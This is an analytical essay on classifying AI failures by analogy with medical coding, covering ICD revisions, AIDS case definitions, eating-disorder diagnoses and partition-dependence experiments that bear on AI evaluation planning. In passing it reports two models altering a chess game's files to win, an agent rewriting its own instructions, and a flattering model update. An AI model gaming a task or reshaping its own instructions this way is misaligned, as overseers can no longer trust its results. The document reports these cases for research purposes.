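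But combined coding works better for recording events than for planning tests, because coders only describe combinations that have happened, while evaluators have to choose which of the possible combinations to test. Five modalities, ten applications and four causes already make 200 combinations. A company that wants one team responsible for each hazard also still has to decide which parent category is primary.

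### AI failures as diseases

Three recent proposals borrow more from medicine than its coding system. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025), a paper in a Frontiers journal, introduces a manual, DSA-1, that lists 45 AI disorders in nine chapters. Each chapter covers a function such as perception, memory or ethics, much as many ICD chapters cover a body system. Each disorder groups failures with similar symptoms or causes, so this taxonomy also mixes axes of classification.

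DSA-1 splits "hallucination", the usual word for an AI system's confident falsehoods, into several disorders, including memory errors, misread prompts and poor retrieval of information. This division could change what evaluators test. An ordinary benchmark might give a single rate of false answers, while a test based on these disorders might ask each question with and without the relevant document to see whether retrieval was at fault.

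The evidence for the 45 disorders is thin. The researchers collected failures from incident databases, academic papers and news reports, then wrote the categories over several drafts with help from language models and without expert consensus. They acknowledge that their sources favour widely publicised cases in English. They recommend measuring agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa but have not yet done it, so nobody knows whether two people would give the same failure the same diagnosis. They also define a disease as "a classifiable AI anomaly or aberrant behavior", so any anomaly they can classify counts as a disease. WHO defines a disease more strictly, as a set of dysfunctions usually defined by features such as a known pattern of symptoms, an underlying explanation, a typical course and a known response to treatment.

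*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) mainly classifies AI research. It lists 15 branches in four divisions, from "model anatomy", the study of a network's internal structure, to "model therapeutics". It matches each kind of AI research with the branch of medicine that deals with a similar problem. Jeong argues that the match is more than a metaphor because doctors and AI engineers both have to work out what is wrong inside a system they cannot observe directly.

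The paper's main evidence comes from 60 experiments with 720 AI agents. They concern a narrower claim, that a model's behaviour depends on how its "Core" (its weights, the numbers that training adjusts) interacts with its "Shell" (its instructions and surroundings). One agent's instruction file changed 14 times in 30 days, and the agent made 12 of those changes itself. Its weights stayed the same, so a test of the model before release would not have covered the agent it became. The experiments do not show that 15 medical branches are the right way to divide the field, and Jeong describes the paper's ideas about treatment as entirely theoretical.

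*M-CARE* uses the same distinction to classify 20 cases of AI misbehaviour. Jeong claims to follow Virchow by sorting them by where the cause lies: in the Core, in the Shell, in a conflict between them, or in the model's context and memory. The paper illustrates this with a model that won't depart from its instructions and another that won't ask about unclear ones. The classification is supposed to separate these similar-looking cases because their causes differ. Yet both appear in the category for side effects of training on human ratings, and the first is also in a second category.

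Most of the proposed causes are also untested. Eight cases come from one AI agent's reports about itself. In one of these, the agent received 76 ambiguous instructions over 30 days, asked no clarifying questions and interpreted 54% of them correctly. Jeong attributes this to training that rewards models for looking competent, but did not compare the agent with one trained differently. A new instruction to ask questions then prevented any rework for ten days. Jeong argues elsewhere in the paper that new instructions can at best relieve the symptoms of a fault in the weights. Either the instruction only relieved the symptoms or the fault was not in the weights, and the case doesn't show which. Jeong also concedes that four of the conditions from this agent may be a single condition.

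Another 11 cases are partly controlled observations or come from published sources, and only one is a fully controlled experiment. In that experiment, two copies of the model Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. Over ten matches without special instructions, they cooperated about 95% of the time. When they were instructed to be aggressive or defensive, the rate fell to about 20%. This is good evidence that instructions can override a model's default behaviour, though no outside group has replicated the result.

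Jeong's ranking of five games by the strength of this effect is less convincing. In Avalon, Codenames and chess, the measured behaviour shifted by 0.22, 0.22 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jeong rescaled these shifts to 0.58, 0.35 and 0.10, so chess, which had the largest shift, ranks below the other two. Jeong warns against comparing the exact values across games but calls the ranking robust.

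The last of M-CARE's five categories covers stress, methodology and "boundary conditions". Its cases share no common mechanism, and it works as a catch-all. It includes the case that would probably worry a safety evaluator most, in which two models told to win at chess altered the game's files instead of playing better moves.

### How far the analogy holds

Farr and Bertillon could group diseases by body site because people have the same organs, and those organs have not changed since 1893. AI developers replace their models within months and may train each one differently. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, while the ninth revision of the ICD was in use for 15 years. Some AI conditions are even shorter-lived. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days.

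Findings may not carry over between models of the same period either. When Jeong ran the cooperation game on small models without special instructions, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B always cooperated, but two copies of Llama 3.1 8B cooperated with each other in only 53% of rounds. Faults that come from a widely used training method may recur more reliably across models. Excessive agreement with users, for instance, has appeared in several models, so a category for it may outlast any one model.

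Farr had a register of deaths to work from. England passed its Registration Act in 1837, and in many places a burial required a death certificate. People drafting new lists could therefore test them on real records. Paris used Bertillon's classification for several years before he presented it in 1893, and the draft of the sixth revision was tested on data from Canada, England and Wales, and the United States. AI has no such register. Its incident databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported, so a rise in one category may reflect more reporting rather than more failures. Researchers could still test a draft taxonomy before anyone adopts it by having several people classify the same incidents with it.

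AI researchers could establish causes much faster than medicine did, because they can run identical copies of a model and change one thing at a time, as Jeong did with Haiku. But M-CARE assigns causes to most of its cases before anyone has tested them by experiment. The ICD's maintainers, by contrast, planned to classify more diseases by cause as knowledge of the causes accumulated.

The analogy is weakest for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators need to test for them before they cause harm. ICD categories cover conditions that people already have, so they offer little guidance on how to name a danger that has not yet occurred. The tenth revision did leave codes beginning with U free for new diseases, but coders can use one only after someone falls ill.

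## Disease counts before and after the categories changed

The recorded count of a disease can change because the disease becomes more or less common, because doctors get better at finding and reporting it, or because the categories change. Statisticians have sometimes classified the same cases under both an old and a new system and published both counts, which can help separate the effect of the new categories from the other causes.

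### The same deaths under ICD-9 and ICD-10

The United States switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 for its death statistics in 1999. The new revision had about 8,000 categories where the old one had about 5,000. It also changed some of the rules coders use to pick one underlying cause when a certificate lists several conditions. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect by double coding, which means classifying the same cases twice. They took 1,852,671 death certificates from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, which already had ICD-9 codes, and classified them again under ICD-10. For each cause they then calculated a comparability ratio:

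C = D₁₀ / D₉

Here D₁₀ is the number of deaths from that cause under ICD-10, and D₉ is the number under ICD-9. Both counts come from the same death certificates, which doctors had completed before anyone recoded them. Any difference between the counts therefore comes from the categories and the way coders apply them, not from an epidemic or a better diagnostic test.

The table shows the study's counts and ratios for seven causes. The last column gives the final ratios, from CDC's *Comparability ratio*. (CDC is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.)

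| Cause of death | Deaths under ICD-9 | Deaths under ICD-10 | Preliminary ratio | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 | 1.5812 |
| Kidney disease (nephritis and related) | 20,242 | 24,939 | 1.2320 | 1.2555 |
| Stroke and related diseases | 129,640 | 137,264 | 1.0588 | 1.0502 |
| Cancer | 461,544 | 464,688 | 1.0068 | 1.0093 |
| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 0.9962 | 1.0022 |
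| Heart disease | 624,405 | 615,564 | 0.9858 | 0.9852 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 | 0.6974 |

The counts for most causes changed very little. Of the 26 final ratios that CDC lists, 19 are within 5% of 1. The counts for suicide and homicide hardly changed, probably because coders seldom have to weigh them against another condition on the death certificate.

Pneumonia is different because it often results from another condition. Under both revisions, coders don't select pneumonia as the underlying cause of death if it was obviously a consequence of another condition on the certificate, but ICD-10 applies this rule to many more conditions. If a patient has a stroke, develops pneumonia and dies, the death is now more likely to be attributed to the stroke.

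The effect on the national figures was large. The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998, under ICD-9, and 63,686 in 1999, under ICD-10. That looks like a fall of 30.7% in one year. To make the years comparable, Anderson and colleagues multiplied the 1998 figure by the ratio:

91,871 × 0.6982 ≈ 64,144

The fall from 64,144 to 63,686 is only 0.7%. Another way to see this is to split the apparent change into two factors:

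63,686 / 91,871 ≈ 0.693 ≈ 0.698 × 0.993

The first factor is the effect of the new classification. The second is everything else, including real change in the disease and any change in how well doctors recognised and recorded it. Double coding separates the two factors but can't separate the causes within the second.

A ratio close to 1 can also result from gains and losses that offset each other. Under ICD-10, cancer gained deaths that used to count as pneumonia. It lost others to HIV, because ICD-10 allows any cancer to be attributed to HIV, while ICD-9 allowed this for only a few.

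The ratio for Alzheimer's disease went out of date quickly. Under ICD-9, if a doctor wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia", the death counted as presenile dementia. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's counts as Alzheimer's disease, and this change accounts for about 95% of the increase in deaths counted as Alzheimer's. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths in the old Alzheimer's category grew by only 6%, while deaths in the presenile dementia category grew by 32%. Anderson and colleagues therefore estimate that the ratio would have been at least 1.69 on 1998 certificates and perhaps as high as 1.9 on those from 1999. Tracking only the old Alzheimer's category would have missed most of this growth, whether it came from the disease or from changes in the words doctors used.

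The revision also changed the ranking of causes of death. Among deaths in 1996, Alzheimer's disease ranked outside the top ten under ICD-9 but eighth under ICD-10, while chronic liver disease dropped out of the top ten.

The study was weakest on the cases hardest to classify. The coding software rejected about a fifth of the year's certificates, including many that involved rare causes, maternal deaths or complications of surgery. Staff had recoded only 13,703 of the rejected certificates by hand in time for the report. Software errors also contributed to the apparent falls in tuberculosis and viral hepatitis. A comparability ratio therefore reflects coding mistakes as well as changes to the categories.

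### The 1993 definition of AIDS

HIV attacks CD4 cells, the white blood cells that coordinate the immune response, and AIDS is the late stage of the infection. For public health statistics, CDC used to count adults and adolescents as having AIDS if they had at least one of 23 clinical conditions. *1993 Revised Classification System for HIV Infection and Expanded Surveillance Case Definition* (Castro, Ward and colleagues) kept those conditions and added everyone with HIV whose CD4 count was below 200 cells per microlitre of blood, or whose CD4 cells made up less than 14% of their lymphocytes. It also added people with HIV who had tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent pneumonia or invasive cervical cancer.

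The definition changed partly because treatment had improved. Drugs were delaying the illnesses on the old list, so the unchanged definition of AIDS excluded a growing number of people with badly damaged immune systems.

Health departments reported 103,500 AIDS cases in 1993, up 111% from 49,016 in 1992, according to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*. They reported 55,432 of the 1993 cases under the new criteria, including 50,061 for a low CD4 count alone. The people the old definition had missed therefore mostly had severe immune damage but no listed illness. They were at an earlier stage of infection, with a median CD4 count of 121, compared with 44 among people who met the old criteria.

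Of the 5,371 people reported with one of the three added illnesses, 26% were women, 63% were Black and 48% were women or heterosexual men who injected drugs, compared with 15%, 35% and 26% of cases that met the old criteria. But these illnesses accounted for only about a tenth of the new cases, so women made up 17% of everyone who qualified under the new criteria. The earlier choice of illnesses had disadvantaged some groups, as Bowker and Star would expect, but most of the increase came from the blood test.

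Part of the jump came from a backlog of cases diagnosed in earlier years. These made up 56% of the cases reported in 1993, compared with 42% in 1992. Reports fell from 33,875 in the first quarter of 1993 to 18,957 in the last.

CDC warns against treating the 48,068 cases that met the old criteria in 1993, a 2% decrease, as the number the old definition would have produced. The new category affected this count too, by changing what people looked for and recorded. Once a clinic had reported a patient because of a blood test, it might not report a listed illness that developed later. On the other hand, staff who followed up such a patient might find an illness they would otherwise have missed. The 1996 death certificates weren't affected in this way, because doctors completed them before the new rules applied.

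CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* later used data from another project to estimate when each person reported for a low CD4 count alone would develop an AIDS-defining illness. The median time to illness was 19 months. It estimated about 60,000 new cases of these illnesses in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, a rise of 3% in a year when reports more than doubled.

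Even the 3% increase is doubtful. The three added illnesses made up 4% of the estimate for 1992 and 8% of the estimate for 1993, and without them the totals would be about 57,600 and 57,000. This removes too many cases, because some of the patients would have developed an illness on the old list anyway, but the adjusted totals give little evidence of a real increase overall. Trends also differed between groups, with estimates rising by 23% among people infected through heterosexual contact and falling by 1% among gay and bisexual men.

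The case definition for children under 13 did not change, so they offer a rough comparison. Their reported cases rose by 24%, from 783 to 968. The new criteria can't have directly caused this rise, but it is a poor guide to the trend among adults because nearly all of these children had caught HIV from their mothers.

### A residual diagnosis that most patients received

The fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-IV) fully recognised two eating disorders, anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa. Patients who needed treatment for an eating disorder that fitted neither category received a residual diagnosis, "eating disorder not otherwise specified".

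Fairburn and Bohn (2005), in *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)*, combined four samples totaling 675 adult outpatients and found that 60% had the residual diagnosis, EDNOS. Their illness was about as severe as that of patients with anorexia or bulimia. Yet researchers had studied treatment only for a small subgroup with binge eating disorder, and in some countries the diagnosis could limit access to treatment or reimbursement. Fairburn and Bohn suspect that the label contributed to the neglect, because people assume that a residual category contains rare or mild cases.

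*Mapping the evidence for the prevention and treatment of eating disorders* also reports finding no treatment studies of the diagnosis in adolescents and young adults. It adds that trials for anorexia and bulimia sometimes enrolled such patients but didn't analyse them separately. Researchers may therefore have tested treatments on these patients without learning how well the treatments worked for them.

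The next edition, DSM-5, lowered the thresholds for anorexia and bulimia and made binge eating disorder a separate diagnosis, as *Clinical characteristics and distinctiveness of DSM-5 eating disorder diagnoses* explains. For example, a woman no longer has to have stopped menstruating to be diagnosed with anorexia. DSM-5 also divided the residual diagnosis into "other specified" and "unspecified", much as the ICD does.

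Caudle, Pang and colleagues (2015), in *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5 on the diagnosis*, applied DSM-5 and the edition before it to the records of 285 patients at a clinic in Melbourne. Under DSM-5, the number with a residual diagnosis fell from 99 (34.7%) to 32 (11.2%), while anorexia diagnoses rose from 130 to 195 and bulimia diagnoses from 56 to 58. Of the 65 patients whose diagnosis changed to anorexia, 49 had not met the old requirement about menstruation. Because both editions were applied to the same records, neither a real change in illness nor better detection could have contributed to these differences.

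Fairburn and Bohn had predicted that relaxing the criteria would have only a modest effect, because they thought most residual cases combined features of anorexia and bulimia in a different way rather than narrowly missing the criteria for either. The Melbourne result doesn't necessarily prove them wrong, because the clinic's patients were underweight on average, which probably meant many near misses for anorexia. *Do DSM-5 Eating Disorder Criteria Overpathologize Normative Eating Patterns* reported a different result in people with obesity: the number with a residual diagnosis fell from 27 to 21, which was not statistically significant, though a sample this small could easily miss a real effect.

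The results of double coding also depend on who does it. One researcher reviewed all the Melbourne records. The team counted some patients with normal weight as anorexic because they had lost weight rapidly or had previously been much heavier. Another team might have called these patients atypical and left them in the residual group.

The Melbourne records contained no cases of binge eating disorder, although it is common in the general population. Caudle and colleagues suggest that the clinic offered no specific treatment for it and that referring doctors may have considered it too mild for a specialist. People with the disorder may therefore never have reached the clinic, in which case recoding its records could not add them to the count.

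The new criteria affect estimates for the general population too. *Feeding and eating disorders in the DSM-5 era* describes a study of 2,825 women in which the share counted as ever having had anorexia rose from 2.2% to 3.6% when the researchers switched to DSM-5.

### Diseases without codes and deaths without useful ones

Most rare diseases don't have an ICD-10 code of their own. Of the 6,527 rare disorders in the Orphanet database, 97.4% correspond to some ICD-10 code, but only 415 (6.4%) match one exactly, according to *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*. The others share codes, so a crosswalk that reported only the 97.4% would make the coverage look almost complete. In Spain, 5,664 Orphanet entries correspond to just 1,700 codes, according to *The interoperability between the Spanish version of the International Classification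 of Diseases*.

Other estimates differ because researchers count diseases and matches differently. *Pareto-principle in rare disease education* cites 517 out of 6,974 diseases, or 7.4%, while Robinson (2012), in *Classification and coding of rare diseases*, gives about 240 out of roughly 8,000, or 3%. These are all shares of diseases rather than patients, so a single code for one of the more common rare diseases may cover more people than codes for hundreds of the rarest. Robinson argues that the lack of codes has kept rare diseases out of national statistics and left them with less funding than their combined prevalence, at least 5% of the population, would justify. That is plausible, but the codes alone are not enough to measure the shortfall.

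ICD-11 should help, since by July 2025 Orphanet had found exact matches for 958 disorders in the ICD-11 list that countries use for statistics, and it was still matching others. When a disease gets its own code, its recorded cases will rise from zero even if no one new falls ill. Some AIDS cases entered the counts this way in 1993. Statisticians could measure this effect by recoding older records, but only those in which a doctor named the disease.

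If a death certificate doesn't have enough information to identify the underlying cause, coders have to use a less informative code, which researchers call a "garbage code" (*Garbage codes in the Norwegian Cause of Death Registry 1996–2019* traces the term to Murray and Lopez in 1996). Some of these codes are worse than others. *Public health utility of cause of death data* reports that a death from "sepsis" could have hundreds of underlying causes, while "unspecified stroke" leaves only a few possibilities.

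The double-coded American certificates give a rough estimate of how common such codes are. Ill-defined conditions, heart failure and septicaemia together accounted for 78,077 deaths under ICD-9 and 82,495 under ICD-10, or 4.2% and 4.5% of the sample. The full share must be higher, because researchers also treat several other codes as uninformative, including pneumonia with no named organism. Pneumonia deaths fell by 21,850, so the total number of uninformative codes may well have fallen too. Coders could reassign those deaths because the certificates already named another condition, but they can't identify the underlying cause under any set of categories if a doctor writes only "heart failure".

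Better forms may help more. Norway used both paper and electronic death certificates between 2018 and 2023, and coders classified both with ICD-10. *The impact of transition from paper to electronic death records* reports that the five most common uninformative codes made up 42.9% of all such codes on paper certificates and 27.7% on electronic ones. The classification was the same, so the difference must come from something else, such as the form, the doctors who used it or the patients who died. These percentages are shares of uninformative codes, so they don't show how many deaths received one.

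### From recorded cases to tests that nobody has written

AI evaluators can use double coding wherever they already have records. A company that revised its risk categories could sort one model's test results under both the old and new lists and publish both sets of counts. Readers could then tell how much of an apparent change came from the revision. The company would need to repeat this for later models, because their failures might be distributed differently, just as the ratio for Alzheimer's disease went out of date within three years.

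The method doesn't work for tests that never took place. The United States registers deaths whatever their cause, so ICD-10 moved pneumonia deaths to other categories without losing any. But if a company has no category for manipulation and never tests for it, it will have no earlier results to recode when it adds the category.

The AIDS definition is a closer parallel, because its main new criterion depended on a blood test. Castro and colleagues estimated that, if everyone with HIV in the United States were diagnosed and had a CD4 test, 120,000 to 190,000 people would have a CD4 count below 200 but none of the listed illnesses. In 1993, health departments reported 50,061 people as having AIDS based on a low count alone. The new category let health departments count these people, but many would remain uncounted until their blood was tested.

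The medical figures also can't predict how much a different list would change the tests that AI evaluators write. To find out, researchers would have to give people different lists before they start looking for hazards.

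## Experiments in which people received different category lists

Since the 1970s, psychologists have given people different lists of categories and compared their judgments about why cars fail to start, which day of the week will be hottest, or how a university should divide its budget.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

A fault tree is an engineering diagram that starts with a system failure and branches into its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) reports experiments on whether people notice when some branches are missing.

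The full tree covered reasons a car might not start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, each with its own list of faults, and a residual category called "all other problems". One group of college students saw this tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category shown. The instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

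Students who allowed for the missing branches would have counted those problems under "other". The table gives the average estimates, in percent, from a later chapter by the same researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, in *Facts vs. Fears*).

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First short tree (29 people) | Second short tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | not shown |
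| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not shown | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "Other" plus the missing branches, from the full-tree estimates | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students with the first short tree attributed 14.0% of starting failures to "other", less than a third of what the full-tree estimates imply. They attributed most of the difference to the causes still listed. In a second study, people with short trees also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start than people with the full tree did.

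The researchers then tried the full tree and the first short tree on professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 mechanics with the full tree gave "other" 6.0%. The 16 with the short tree gave it 21.5%, but needed to give it 44.1% to match the estimates of those with the full tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics added 15.5 of the missing branches' 38.1 percentage points to "other", while the students added only 6.2 of 39.0. With so few mechanics, this difference could be due to chance, and both groups fell far short of the full amount.

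People gave incompatible answers to the same question depending on which tree they saw. The experiment can't show which group was closest to the truth, because the target figures come from other people's estimates rather than repair records.

One possible explanation is availability, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. People readily think of a branch that is printed but may not think of one that is missing. Slovic and colleagues describe signs of the same shortcut in estimates of how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. The typical estimate was 5,582 for homicide and 1,476 for diabetes, although diabetes killed about twice as many people. With the true death rates held constant, people's estimates correlated strongly with the number of deaths that two newspapers had reported for each cause (0.89 and 0.85). The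 influence may run in both directions, since public opinion can also affect what newspapers cover. The people who write category lists probably use this shortcut too, which would make them more likely to include a category for a widely reported hazard.

### Support theory

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves, so two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, roughly the strength of the evidence that a person can think of for it. The judged probability of a description Eᵢ is its share of the support for everything on the list:

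P(Eᵢ) = s(Eᵢ) / Σⱼ s(Eⱼ)

The theory assumes that a broad description has no more support than its parts have when someone names them separately:

s(A or B) ≤ s(A) + s(B)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "natural causes" of death has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" has 4. A person would then say that 60% of deaths are natural. If the list replaces "natural causes" with heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, each might have a support of 3, which raises the natural share to 9 out of 13, or 69%. If the list instead keeps "natural causes" whole and replaces "unnatural causes" with accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes, each with a support of 2, the natural share falls to 6 out of 12, or 50%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the predictions that dividing a category raises its judged probability and that dividing its rivals lowers it.

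The effect can be strong enough that people contradict themselves. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) cites an experiment in which many people would pay more for insurance covering hospital stays for "any disease or accident" than for "any reason", although the second policy includes everything in the first. A few researchers have found the opposite pattern, in which the parts together receive less than the whole.

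The effect is also weaker when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. An evaluation team could ask its experts how many of the next 100 incidents will involve cyberattacks, rather than how likely a cyberattack is. This would probably not remove the problem, because the effect appeared in the car experiment, which already asked about frequencies.

### The pull towards equal shares

In related experiments published in 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people to estimate the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, and others to estimate the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hotter or it isn't), while the second suggests seven. Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather may start by giving each possibility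 the same probability, which is 1/2 under the first wording and 1/7 under the second. Psychologists call this starting point the ignorance prior.

Three questions followed this pattern. Among people who received the second kind of wording, 49% gave the equal share it suggested, compared with 19% of those who received the first. To test whether the second wording simply makes people name lower numbers, Fox and Rottenstreich asked about the probability that the warmest day would fall between Monday and Friday. Five days out of seven is 71%, so the second wording should raise the answer in this case. The average answer was 61% with the first wording and 72% with the second.

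The general name for this effect is partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the list partitions, or divides, the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people begin with equal shares for everything on the list and then adjust too little towards what they believe. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes the result as a weighted average, which can be written as

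P(Eᵢ) = w × b(Eᵢ) + (1 − w) × 1/n

b(Eᵢ) is the share the person would give a category on its merits, n is the number of categories, and w is the weight on the person's own judgement. The list makes no difference if w is 1, and every category gets the same share if w is 0.

Suleymanov derives a similar pull from two competing wishes: to report something close to one's belief and to avoid committing to any answer. The person chooses the probabilities P that minimise

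λ × D(P‖π) + (1 − λ) × D(P‖u)

where π is the person's belief, u gives every category an equal share, and D is a measure of how far P is from each of them. The solution is

P(Eᵢ) = π(Eᵢ)^λ / Σⱼ π(Eⱼ)^λ

Again, 1 means an accurate report and 0 means equal shares. When Suleymanov fitted this formula to data from an earlier experiment on coin flips, a single value of λ improved the fit overall, but for some lists it fit worse than assuming no pull. The strength of the pull seems to vary from one list to another, so nobody can apply a value from these experiments to a list of AI risks.

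Fox and Clemen argue that earlier explanations of the car experiment, including availability, cannot fully account for partition dependence, but equal shares cannot fully explain the experiment either. An even split among the four categories on the first short tree would give "other" 25%, and the full-tree estimates imply 46.8%. A compromise should fall between those two figures, yet the students gave "other" only 14.0%. People apparently give a residual category less than an equal share, perhaps because nothing on the page reminds them of what it contains.

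### Dividing a budget

Evaluators have to divide time and money as well as estimate probabilities. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, asked people to divide hypothetical donations among one international charity fund and four local ones. The international fund received 21% on average when the five funds appeared as separate options, and 55% when the four local funds appeared under a single "local" heading. Everyone could see all five funds in both versions, so forgetting can't explain the difference. An AI taxonomy with broad headings and narrower subcategories could have the same effect on a team, even if the team had read all of it.

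Another of their experiments concerned student financial aid. Xing, Williams and colleagues repeated it in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (2020) with 121 people, mostly students, at Wesleyan University in the United States. Participants divided an aid budget among six ranges of family income. One list had five ranges up to $75,000 and one above it, while the other had one range up to $75,000 and five above it. The instructions said participants could give 0% or 100% to any range.

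People with the first list gave families earning up to $75,000 an average of 94.7% of the money, and people with the second list gave them 49.4%. In the original experiment, the averages were 95.9% and 47.7%. Both groups favoured poorer families, but changing the list shifted almost half the budget.

The participants may have taken the list as a hint from someone who knew more. Xing and colleagues tested this indirectly by showing 98 other people both lists side by side and having them choose one by the last digit of their student number. These people could see that the ranges were arbitrary, and the figures were still 93.0% and 51.7%. Telling evaluators that a taxonomy is one of several possible may therefore do little to reduce its effect on them.

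### An illustration with 100 evaluator-days

Suppose a company has 100 evaluator-days before it releases a model, and it divides them evenly among the categories on its list. If the categories are "misuse" and "loss of control", each gets 50 days. The company then replaces "misuse" with biological, chemical and cyber misuse, though it has learned nothing new about either danger. Each of the four categories now gets 25 days, so loss of control falls from 50 days to 25 while misuse as a whole rises from 50 to 75.

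Most companies would not divide the time quite so mechanically. Suppose the staff think, on the merits, that loss of control deserves 30 days. If the weighted-average formula applied to days as well as to probabilities, loss of control would receive:

| Weight on the staff's own judgement | Days with two categories | Days with four categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |

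In the middle row, the longer list brings the staff closer to the 30 days they think right. Splitting a category can therefore correct one distortion while introducing another, and whether the result is better depends on how much attention the category deserved. An even split may be reasonable for a team that has no idea which danger is greater, but that team's allocation is also the most affected by how its list is divided.

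The number of days given to a category also doesn't determine how many test items it gets. A controlled trial with human participants can take weeks, while an automated benchmark may run overnight, so a category could lose half its days and still end up with more test items than the others.

### Replications and failures to replicate

In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of Fox and Rottenstreich's experiments with 603 American adults online. For each question wording, the table shows the probability given by an equal split across the categories the wording suggests, and the median answer participants gave.

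| Event | Share suggested by first wording | Median answer | Share suggested by second wording | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 23.75% | 14% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 50% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 50% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| A particular applicant gets a job offer | 50% | 70% | 10% | 50% |

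All five medians moved in the predicted direction. The differences were mostly smaller than in the original, and the one for IBM was not statistically significant. Most people who saw the first wording gave answers well away from 50%, so they were not simply assigning equal probability to two possibilities.

The replication found that the wording had no effect on whether people chose a certain $10 or a chance of $50 if IBM's shares rose the most. In the original study, which used General Motors instead of IBM, 23% took the gamble under the first wording and 11% under the second. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. Only the original participants had a chance of winning real money, which may have affected the results.

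Ding and Feldman call this a mostly successful replication, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". "Mixed" seems fairer, because the lacrosse result was significant on one statistical test but not another, and Ding and Feldman decided only after the analysis how many of the first three questions had to succeed for that experiment to count as replicated.

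*Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* (Reichelson, Zax and colleagues, 2018) reports three attempts to replicate another experiment from Fox, Ratner and Lieb's paper, in which people chose sweets from several bowls. The original participants had spread their choices across the bowls, but the replications found no such effect. Ding and Feldman cite a different, successful replication of the same paper, by Feldman and another colleague. People usually know which sweets they like, so the arrangement of the bowls may have little effect on their choices.

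Other evidence fits that explanation. Fox and colleagues found weaker effects among people with more relevant experience or stronger preferences, and Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject. But leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes drawing up such lists for others, still showed it. Xing and colleagues had expected Wesleyan students to hold firm views because the university had recently changed its admissions policy amid protests over financial aid. But the effect was as large as in the original study, and students who received aid were no less susceptible.

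Researchers have also found partition dependence in lawyers, doctors and professional forecasters, according to Suleymanov. Options traders showed it when they didn't know the probabilities, but their choices followed standard economic theory when they did. AI evaluators who have to weigh a rare catastrophe against a common nuisance usually don't know the probabilities either.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the category list still affected people's judgments when they gave a range instead of a single figure. *Interior Additivity* proposes a correction based on the weighted-average model and gives preliminary evidence that it reduces the bias. A simpler precaution would be to have separate groups of staff divide the same budget using different lists, then discuss any large differences before fixing the plan.

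### From these experiments to AI evaluation

The people in these experiments were not evaluating AI systems. They worked briefly from a list that someone else had written, while an evaluation team may spend weeks with a model and can revise its plan when the model does something unexpected. The financial aid result is therefore no basis for predicting that a new taxonomy would shift half of a company's testing budget. It does make it likely that a team will put more effort into a category when the taxonomy divides it, at least if the team has little hard evidence about which dangers matter most.

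It is less clear whether a list stops people from finding hazards it leaves out. The students with short fault trees estimated how common various causes were, and nobody asked them to think of new ones. Someone who gave "other" 14% might still have named the ignition system if asked what was missing. The second car study suggests that AI company staff who work from a short list could underestimate the total risk as well as the risk in the missing categories.

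In AI evaluation, researchers could randomly assign people to label the same prompts or incident reports either by modality or by cause, then ask them which items need further testing. As with the double-coded death certificates, any difference between the groups' answers beyond chance would come from the categories. However, this design couldn't show which hazards people would have looked for on their own.

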